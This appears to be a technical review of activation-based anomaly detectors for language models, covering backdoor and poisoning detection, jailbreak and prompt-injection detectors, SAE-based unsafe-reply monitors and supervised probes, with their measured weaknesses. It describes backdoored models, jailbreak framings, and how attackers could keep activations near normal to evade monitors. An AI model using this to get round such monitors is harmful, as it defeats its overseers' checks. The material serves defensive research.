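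Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, argue that neural collapse makes this worse by concentrating variance in the principal subspace. In a WideResNet, the variance inside the subspace was 28 times the variance outside it for CIFAR-10, and 490 times for CIFAR-100. Their method, D-KNN, searches for neighbours separately inside and outside the subspace. It subtracts from each distance the average for normal inputs, divides by their standard deviation, and averages the two results. If normal inputs have an average distance of 0.1 outside the subspace, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a distance of 1 is 18 standard deviations above average.

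With a threshold that accepts 95% of normal CIFAR-100 images, the ordinary nearest-neighbour score missed 31.3% of handwritten digits, and D-KNN missed 2.3%. Averaged over seven sets of anomalies, D-KNN reduced the miss rate from 36.8% to 26.7%. But the digits were already easy to detect with a confidence score, since the energy score missed only 0.01% of them. D-KNN also did worse than the ordinary score on some sets, such as ImageNet-O, where it missed 74.5% compared with 64.9%.

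Giving more weight to low-variance directions does not always help. On the same network and digits, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.43, meaning the digits tended to get slightly lower anomaly scores than CIFAR-100 images, and ViM reached only 0.67. This may be because the digits produce short activation vectors, which are close to the mean and the subspace in absolute terms. D-KNN avoids this by first rescaling all activations to the same length.

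### Too few samples for the weak directions

Mahalanobis distance gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate. The covariance matrix of n samples has rank at most n − 1, so if there are no more samples than dimensions, some estimated variances are zero and the formula divides by zero.

Having somewhat more samples than dimensions is still not enough to estimate the variances accurately. If the true variance is 1 in all of 1,000 dimensions, the variances estimated from 2,000 samples range from about 0.09 to 2.9. In the direction with the lowest estimate, the detector divides by 0.09 instead of 1. For Gaussian data, the squared distance averages about 2,000 for new normal inputs but 1,000 for the 2,000 samples used to estimate the variances. A threshold set on those samples would flag nearly every new input, so the threshold has to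 come from separate normal data.

Adding a small constant c to every variance reduces this problem but also hides some real anomalies. With c = 0.1 in the three-axis example, the squared distance of the activation on the third axis drops from 100 to 9. Computing the distance to the subspace doesn't require dividing by variances, but it still requires enough samples to find the subspace.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the number of reference images affects detection. With 1% of the ImageNet training set, about 12,800 images, the AUROCs of ViM and the rescaled Mahalanobis distance stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their full-set values on all three networks. The AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score on the vision transformer fell from 0.78 to 0.45. The smaller set still has at least six images per dimension for every network, so the test provides little evidence about cases with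 fewer samples than dimensions.

### Outliers in the reference data

Anomalies in the reference data inflate the variance in their own direction, which makes similar anomalies look normal. If a share p of the reference activations has the same offset R along a direction with normal variance λ, the squared Mahalanobis distance of each along that direction is

(1 − p)²R² / (λ + p(1 − p)R²)

The offset adds less than (1 − p)/p to the group's squared distance, however large R is, where p is the group's share of the reference data. The limit is 9 for a group that makes up 10% of the data and 99 for a group that makes up 1%. In 1,000 dimensions, normal activations have an average squared distance of 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, so even an increase of 99 is only about two standard deviations. If the offset direction becomes one of the principal components, the offset adds nothing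 to the distance to the subspace.

Massive activations have a similar effect in a language model. An ordinary token could move a long way in their direction without noticeably changing its Mahalanobis distance. The remedies are to exclude the tokens that have massive activations or to estimate the covariance robustly.

### How many directions to keep

In the three-axis example, a one-dimensional subspace leaves out the second axis, so normal activations are typically about 1 unit away from it, and an anomaly 1 unit along the third axis does not stand out. With two dimensions, the typical normal distance drops to 0.1, so the same anomaly is ten times farther from the subspace than a typical normal activation. With three dimensions, the subspace fills the whole space and every distance is zero. The subspace therefore needs enough dimensions to cover most normal variation, but few enough to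 leave out the directions in which anomalies appear.

Wang and colleagues recommend keeping between a third and two thirds of the dimensions when there are more classes than dimensions, and found that ViM's performance changed little over a wide range of numbers of dimensions kept. Peng and colleagues keep one direction fewer than the number of classes for CIFAR-10, and enough directions to hold 95% of the variance for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A rule based on variance is risky with massive activations. In the middle of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, it would keep only one direction.

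Detectors that look for poisoned groups also require a choice of how many components to use. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, studied attacks on models that process computer code. They varied the number of top components from 1 to 50, the model that supplied the activations, and the share of data removed. No single configuration was best for all attacks, and the usual settings were not the best in two thirds of the attack scenarios. In one of these scenarios, the attack still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.3% of the time with the best ones.

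They also found that the share of poisoned examples removed was a poor guide to whether the attack still worked after retraining. A likely reason is that an attack needs very little poison to work. All of their attacks succeeded every time with 1% of the training data poisoned, so if 5% of the data were poisoned, a filter that removed 80% of the poisoned examples could leave the backdoor fully working.

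## How well do these detectors work on language models?

A language model can give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. For example, a model with a backdoor might approve a piece of code only because the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and the answer alone would not reveal this. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which Christiano and Xu proposed in 2022, aims to flag such cases from the model's internal processing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) defines the task in terms of a defender who has a trained model and a trusted set of inputs on which the model behaves normally. For each new input, the defender has to decide whether the output comes from the same internal processes as on the trusted inputs, without knowing in advance what a fault would look like.

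Researchers mostly test detectors on faults they have planted, because they have no reliable supply of models that deceive or reason abnormally without being made to.

### Models with two ways of answering

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions, city populations and text sentiment.

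The trusted set contained only easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like ones. A detector therefore had to ignore the change in difficulty and the new names, and respond only to the change in how the model answered.

Johnston and colleagues tested detectors in two settings. In the online setting, the detector has only trusted data before it scores a new input. In the offline setting, it can also use the whole unlabelled test set. The best offline method was quantum entropy scoring, with a mean AUROC of 0.791 on Llama and 0.936 on Mistral. The best online scores were 0.762 and 0.852, while plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.741 and 0.816.

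These averages combine tasks with very different results. On the five arithmetic tasks, the average over all detectors was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. Detection was much harder on the other tasks, especially for Llama.

| Task | Mistral, mean AUROC | Llama, mean AUROC | Did Llama learn the faulty rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
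| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |

Three of Llama's low scores mean little because its behaviour did not change on those tasks, so there was nothing to detect. The population task is also flawed because nearly all the easy questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard ones "false". The detectors failed most clearly on the sentiment task, where the model did switch to the faulty rule but they barely detected the change.

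### Detecting the name instead of the process

In the original version of these datasets, every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every anomalous prompt contained Bob. A detector could do well just by flagging prompts without the name Alice. When Johnston and colleagues added the other names, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance on Mistral fell or stayed the same on every task except modular addition, and on many tasks it fell a lot.

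The new version may not fully solve this problem. Mistral hardly learned the faulty rule for modular addition, yet the detectors had an average AUROC of 0.878 on that task. They probably picked up some other difference between the two groups of prompts. During fine-tuning, the model had to learn which names belong to which group, so its activations may represent the group even on tasks where it answers both groups the same way.

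### Why most detectors succeed and fail together

A task that was easy for one detector was usually easy for the others. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, which compares the density of reference data around an activation with the density around its neighbours. It correlated at 0.99 with the AUROC of a count of SAE latents that had never been active on trusted data. The choice of score therefore matters less than whether the two groups of activations are far enough apart.

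Johnston and colleagues measured this separation as

(distance between the two groups' centres)² / (total variance)

No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1.

A simple calculation gives about the same range. Suppose activations have a variance of 1 in each of 4,096 directions. At a ratio of 0.01, the centres are 6.4 apart, which adds 41 to the squared Mahalanobis distance of an anomaly. But normal activations have an average squared distance of 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91, so the AUROC is only about 0.63. At a ratio of 0.1, the centres are about 20 apart, the squared distance rises by about 410, and the AUROC is above 0.99. The agreement is only rough because real activations are not spread this evenly.

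A gap of 6.4 is also more than six standard deviations along the line between the centres, so someone who knew that line could separate the groups almost perfectly. The anomaly detector is not given that direction. It has to add up deviations over all 4,096 directions, and the noise in the others hides the gap.

In the offline setting, a detector can find the direction from the test batch if anomalies are common. The same gap raises the variance along that direction from 1 to about 11 when half the batch is anomalous, but only to 1.4 when 1% is. Johnston and colleagues used test sets in which anomalies were common, so their offline results probably overstate how well the method would detect rare ones.

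Measurements other than activations can add a more independent signal. Detectors that estimated how much each attention head affected the answer did worse on average than activation-based detectors, but their scores had a correlation of only 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance scores, and they sometimes beat chance where activation-based detectors did not. Simply combining the two kinds of feature did not improve the results.

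Lyons Keenan and colleagues detect anomalies without using activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record how well each copy reproduces the original model's output on the new input and on each trusted input. If two inputs rely on the same weights, the same alterations should degrade the output on both, so the method flags an input as anomalous if its scores have a low average correlation with those of the trusted inputs. This reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several types of language-model backdoor, but every input has to pass through every altered copy.

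### A detector built on sparse autoencoder latents

Planted rules are a narrow test of these detectors. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) applied anomaly detection to harmful replies from six models. They argue that anomaly detection can work despite the high dimension of activations because sparse autoencoder latents are locally sparse.

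A typical activation here uses about 100 of 16,384 latents. Local sparsity is a stronger condition, on all the safe activations in a neighbourhood taken together:

average size of (all latents active anywhere in the neighbourhood) ≪ 16,384

For example, 1,000 neighbouring activations might have 100 active latents each. They are locally sparse if they share the same 100, but not if they use all 16,384 between them. Different neighbourhoods may use different latents, so local sparsity doesn't require all the data to lie in one small subspace.

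The simpler of their two methods, FreqMask-KM, works as follows:

1. Run the SAE on activations from about 165,000 safe replies.
2. Group the resulting lists of latent scores into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means.
3. Keep the latents that are active on the most safe replies, between 25 and 400 of them depending on the model. This list, the mask, is the same for every cluster.
4. For a new reply, find the nearest cluster centre and add up the absolute differences from it over the kept latents.
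5. Flag the reply if the sum exceeds a threshold.

If the mask keeps two latents whose scores at the nearest centre are 4 and 1, a reply that scores 9 and 2 on them gets an anomaly score of 5 + 1 = 6. The other 16,382 latents don't affect this score.

The other method, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask for each cluster. On four of the models it also learns a small low-rank correction to the SAE. Its anomaly score is the SAE's reconstruction error after these changes.

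The detector uses activations from one layer at the last token of the model's reply, so it can keep a harmful reply from the user only if the operator withholds the text until it is complete. The safe data include the models' refusals of jailbreak attempts. On those prompts, the detector has to distinguish refusals from harmful answers once the reply is finished, rather than recognise an attack in advance.

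### Results on six models

The unsafe examples came from three sources: harmful requests, hateful language, and jailbreaks made by eight attack methods. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three sources, followed by the share of unsafe replies detected when 5% of safe replies cause false alarms. The supervised probe is a linear classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe replies.

| Model | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Mahalanobis | Gaussian mixture | Supervised probe |
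|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 / 68% | 0.896 / 69% | 0.892 / 46% | 0.881 / 66% | 0.993 / 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 / 46% | 0.912 / 45% | 0.913 / 41% | 0.906 / 38% | 0.972 / 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 / 43% | 0.917 / 58% | 0.914 / 46% | 0.942 / 64% | 0.993 / 96% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.900 / 54% | 0.919 / 72% | 0.843 / 42% | 0.925 / 73% | 0.990 / 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 / 26% | 0.904 / 64% | 0.901 / 64% | 0.861 / 62% | 0.983 / 94% |
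| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 / 29% | 0.794 / 36% | 0.756 / 26% | 0.780 / 34% | 0.982 / 88% |

On the five larger models, FreqMask-KM has an AUROC of 0.856 to 0.937, compared with 0.972 to 0.993 for the supervised probe. The gap in detection rates is much larger. On Llama 3, where its AUROC is highest, FreqMask-KM still misses more than half of the unsafe replies at a 5% false-alarm rate. If one reply in 1,000 were unsafe, it would catch about 46 of the 100 unsafe replies in every 100,000 and flag nearly 5,000 safe ones.

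Averaging over the three sources also overstates how well the method works. When Chen and colleagues pooled all the unsafe examples, FreqMask-KM detected between 0% and 30% of them at the same false-alarm rate, so examples from the larger sources must be harder to detect.

Chen and colleagues conclude from the weak results on Qwen2 1.5B that the quality of a model's representations limits unsupervised detection. But the supervised probe reached 0.982 on that model, so the activations do contain a difference between safe and unsafe replies that a linear classifier can detect and the unsupervised methods miss.

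### How much the settings matter

None of these detectors learns its parameters from unsafe examples, but Chen and colleagues chose settings such as the number of clusters by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples to compute. These settings can change the AUROC substantially. On Ministral, FreqMask-KM scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but only about 0.77 with 25 or 100, a difference Chen and colleagues could not explain. On Qwen3, a mask of 50 latents gave an AUROC of 0.378, worse than chance, while a mask of 200 gave 0.915.

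Instead, they followed a rule of thumb and picked a layer from the middle or later part of each model. For Llama 3 they used layer 25, which gave an AUROC of 0.956 on the jailbreaks, compared with 0.799 for layer 24 and 0.785 for layer 28. Part of this variation may come from training a new SAE for each layer, but a user without unsafe examples would have no way to know which layer to use.

### Is local sparsity the reason it works?

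To show that neighbourhoods are low-dimensional, Chen and colleagues counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance within each cluster. The median was 17.5 for GPT-OSS, 20 for Qwen3, 22 for Llama 3, 36 for Qwen2 and 40.5 for Ministral. They left out Gemma, whose mask has only 25 latents.

Locality only partly explains why these numbers are small. All but the most frequent latents in each cluster were discarded before its dimension was measured, which limits the possible dimension to 50 for GPT-OSS. The full set of latent scores, without clusters or masks, also needed only 78 components for GPT-OSS, 72 for Llama 3 and 43 for Qwen3. In GPT-OSS, the single global mask reduced the number to 18, about the same as the separate masks. The component count also differs from local sparsity as defined, because a latent that is active on a single reply counts fully towards the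 neighbourhood's set of latents but adds almost nothing to its variance.

A better test is to compare detectors that use local sparsity with those that don't. The table gives the mean AUROC over the five larger models.

| Detector | Uses clusters | What it compares | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | No | Raw activations | 0.893 |
| Gaussian mixture | Yes | Raw activations | 0.903 |
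| Distance to the nearest centre | Yes | All SAE latents | 0.806 |
| FreqMask-KM | Yes | The most frequent latents overall | 0.904 |
| FreqMask-KM with separate masks | Yes | The most frequent latents in each cluster | 0.790 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | Yes | Reconstruction with a learned mask per cluster | 0.909 |

The Gaussian mixture nearly ties with both new methods, although it uses neither an SAE nor a mask. Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't use clusters, is only 0.011 behind FreqMask-KM. Choosing the most frequent latents separately in each cluster is the most direct way to exploit local sparsity, but it does far worse than using one list for all clusters. LearnedMask-LoRA uses local masks and has the highest mean, but it also uses a different score and sometimes an extra correction, so its result does not isolate the effect of the masks.

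A mask does not always help. When the mask was switched off and the number of clusters was chosen again, FreqMask-KM's score fell by 0.119 on GPT-OSS and 0.090 on Gemma, but changed by at most 0.014 on the other four models.

Unsafe replies also use nearly the same latents as safe ones. Within a cluster, Chen and colleagues listed the kept latents that were active on most safe replies and those active on most unsafe replies. The median overlap between the two lists was at least 94% in every model. Safe and unsafe replies differ in how strongly these latents are active, so a detector that only checked which latents were active would find little difference between them.

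Chen and colleagues argue that any successful method must exploit local sparsity, either by design or implicitly. The near-tie with the Gaussian mixture is consistent with this claim, but no rival method's success could count against it. Their results do support the more modest conclusion that a few dozen to a few hundred latents hold about as much useful information for this task as the whole activation.

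### What the accompanying theorem covers

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much data FreqMask-KM needs. It compares the fitted detector with an ideal version based on unlimited safe data. Apart from errors in the clustering itself, the share of safe replies on which the two disagree is at most proportional to

√(s/(nπ))

where n is the number of safe examples, π is the share of them in the smallest cluster, and s is the largest number of kept latents that vary within any cluster. The total number of latents, d, matters only for finding the right mask. This requires

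n ≥ 8 ln(4d/δ)/γ²

where δ is the permitted probability of failure and γ is the gap in frequency between the last latent in the mask and the first one left out. Doubling d barely changes the required n, which is the sense in which high dimension does little harm.

The gap, γ, matters much more. With 165,000 examples, 16,384 latents and a 5% chance of failure, it has to be at least 0.026. For Llama 3's mask, the share of safe replies that activate the 400th most frequent latent would have to be at least 2.6 percentage points higher than the share for the 401st, which is unlikely so far down the list. The method may work without finding exactly the right mask, but then the theorem doesn't apply. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also doesn't show whether unsafe replies will have higher scores, because that depends on the unsafe data.

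### Unfamiliar harmless text

The safe replies in the main test came from the same sources as the training data. Chen and colleagues then added harmless replies from two unfamiliar sources, one with descriptions of everyday situations to complete and the other with ordinary requests for help. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models, and was worse than chance on three of them.

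They repaired the detector with labels for 1% of the unsafe replies and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless ones, or roughly 3,100 and 540 examples. The labels, together with half of the held-out safe replies, serve to rescale the scores in each cluster c:

new score = a_c × old score + b_c

Suppose harmless replies in one cluster score about 8 and unsafe replies in another score about 5. No single threshold can flag the unsafe replies without also flagging the harmless ones. Subtracting 5 from every score in the first cluster fixes this by lowering its harmless replies to about 3. The last two columns of the table show how often the detector flagged the unfamiliar harmless replies at a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar ones.

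| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Harmless flagged before | Harmless flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.522 | 0.973 | 73% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.712 | 0.978 | 16% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.386 | 0.985 | 83% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.750 | 0.969 | 12% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.454 | 0.962 | 62% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.265 | 0.986 | 92% | 0.2% |

The repair works because unsafe replies and unfamiliar harmless replies fall into different clusters. In every model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe replies, one to three contained half of the unfamiliar harmless ones, and no cluster was in both groups. One of Llama 3's clusters held 60,372 unsafe replies and only 510 safe ones. A reply's cluster is therefore almost enough to classify it, and its distance from the cluster's centre may add little.

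The repaired detector is therefore partly a supervised classifier. Labelling only about ten replies of each kind raised FreqMask-KM's AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892. But the labelled harmless replies came from the same two sources as the harmless replies in the test, so the experiment did not test how the repaired detector would handle a third, unfamiliar source. Replies from such a source might well fall into a cluster the detector has learned to treat as unsafe.

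### Fingerprints across layers

The best layer for detection is hard to guess, so Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use all of them. Their detector needs only 200 normal examples and makes its decision before the model writes anything. At the last token of the prompt, it works as follows:

1. Subtract each layer's activation from the next layer's, which leaves what one layer added to the residual stream.
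2. Subtract the normal average from each coordinate of this difference and divide by that coordinate's normal standard deviation. The length of the resulting vector is the layer's score.
3. Put the scores of all layers on a common scale and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the whole list.

The second step ignores correlations between coordinates because 200 examples are too few to estimate them. The third step can include correlations between layers because there are only 28 to 48 layers, but Min and colleagues still pull the estimated covariance towards a simpler one to make the estimate more stable.

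Researchers tested the method on backdoors, jailbreaks, and prompt injections (instructions hidden in text the model has to process).

| Threat | Result over four models |
|---|---|
| Backdoors | 0.7–4.2% of triggered inputs got through |
| Jailbreaks using the "DAN" role-play template | 92–100% detected |
| Jailbreaks with an optimised string of characters | 66–99% detected |
| Jailbreaks with milder role-play | 62–100% detected |
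| Injected text instructions | 100% detected |
| Injected code in questions about code | 43–100% detected |

The backdoor figures leave out two models that behaved as if triggered even on normal inputs. The detector missed about 77% of triggered inputs in these models, and including them raises the average miss rate from 4.2% to 9.4% for Llama 3 and from 1.3% to 6.8% for Qwen2.5-14B.

The main drawback of these detectors is false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 10%, but the actual rate was 12.5–15.7% in the backdoor tests and reached 22% on some jailbreak tests. At the backdoor rates, a service that blocked every flagged request would reject about one harmless request in seven, which would make it hard to use.

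It is also unclear how much the detector responds to misbehaviour rather than to unusual text. Harmful requests without a jailbreak set off the detector 27% of the time on Llama 3 and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B. Calibration on general instructions did not carry over to emails or questions about code, which suggests the same sensitivity to unfamiliar harmless text as in FreqMask-KM. Longer injected prompts did not get higher scores, so length is not the explanation.

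### Distance to a subspace of framings

Some jailbreaks make a harmful request look harmless, for instance by presenting it as a scene in a film script, without using odd strings or templates. *Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) introduces *FrameShield*, a detector that looks for unusual framing (how a prompt presents its request) separately from the goal (what the prompt asks for).

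A small network first learned to turn each activation into two vectors, one for the goal and one for the framing. It trained on pairs of prompts that shared either a goal or a framing, but not both. It learned to give similar goal vectors to prompts with the same goal, and similar framing vectors to prompts with the same framing.

FrameShield then fits principal components to the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts and keeps the strongest components, enough to explain 80% of the variance. It rescales every component to a variance of 1. A prompt's anomaly score is the squared length of the part of its framing vector outside the kept components. Because of the rescaling, this equals the squared Mahalanobis distance with the kept components left out. The threshold is the 95th percentile of scores for harmless prompts.

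On the paper's own set of reframed prompts, the version of the new method that reads the last layer classified 58–82% of prompts correctly, depending on the model. JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses internal activations, got 59–75%. The last-layer version was better than JBShield on seven of eight models but clearly worse on Llama 2 7B (58% compared with 73%). Another version, which reads the layer where harmful and harmless prompts differ most, got 74–94% and was better than JBShield on all eight models, but choosing that layer requires harmful examples.

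The network's training data also included harmful prompts, so even the last-layer version isn't purely a model of normal inputs. The network also didn't separate framing from goal very well. In Llama 3 8B, differences in framing explained 22% of the variance in the framing vectors, and differences in goal explained 18%. FrameShield may therefore detect unusual goals as well as unusual framings.

### Comparison with supervised probes

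Developers who monitor activations for misuse generally use supervised probes, which are small classifiers trained on labelled examples. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Beam-501B-A23B, a Reflection AI model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates its score at every token, so it can interrupt a reply halfway through. It was trained on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation, each containing a single request, action or explanation.

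With a threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful pieces, while a separate language model that read the text detected 72.7%. Running the probe on an additional GPU reduced the tokens the system could produce per second by 0.6%. Alfano and colleagues note that earlier probes were less accurate than language-model classifiers when used alone, so developers often combine the two.

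The anomaly detectors face different tasks, so their numbers are not directly comparable with these. Chen and colleagues give a fairer comparison because they tested all their methods on the same replies. At 5% false alarms, the supervised probe detected 91–96% of unsafe replies on the five larger models, while the best unsupervised method for each model detected 46–73%. We would expect this gap if safe and unsafe replies differ along a few directions, since the probe can learn those directions from labels, which a detector trained only on normal data lacks. Min and colleagues found a smaller gap on jailbreaks. LLMScan, a supervised detector, beat their detector by 0.16 in AUROC on Llama 3 but by only 0.03 on Qwen2.5-14B, and it needed 65 to 113 times as much computation per prompt.

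Supervised detectors can also use low-rank structure. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2025), a small preliminary study, compressed GPT-J activations into low-rank factors and trained ordinary classifiers on them. The best classifier separated 240 jailbreak and harmless prompts with an F1 score of about 94%. The F1 score accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms.

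All these comparisons favour supervision, because the probes were trained and tested on the same kinds of harm. Probes can do much worse on data unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts failed to generalise to long ones, and that training on long texts cost more than ten times as much for similar results. Attackers can also adapt to either kind of detector, for example by finding inputs that cause harmful behaviour while keeping the activations close to normal. Detection rates on fixed sets of attacks are therefore likely to overstate how well the detectors work against such attackers.

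Anomaly detection is most useful when the failure is new. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training a guard model, a language model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, on data that left out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lying about the use of tools. For example, every call to an outside tool in the training data succeeded and was labeled "safe". When a call failed in the test and the assistant claimed it had worked, the guard model classified the conversation as safe, but an anomaly detector could flag the unfamiliar error.

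At a low false-alarm rate, the guard model alone detected 39% of the new failures on average. Adding two anomaly scores, Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than using a guard model with 20 times as many parameters.
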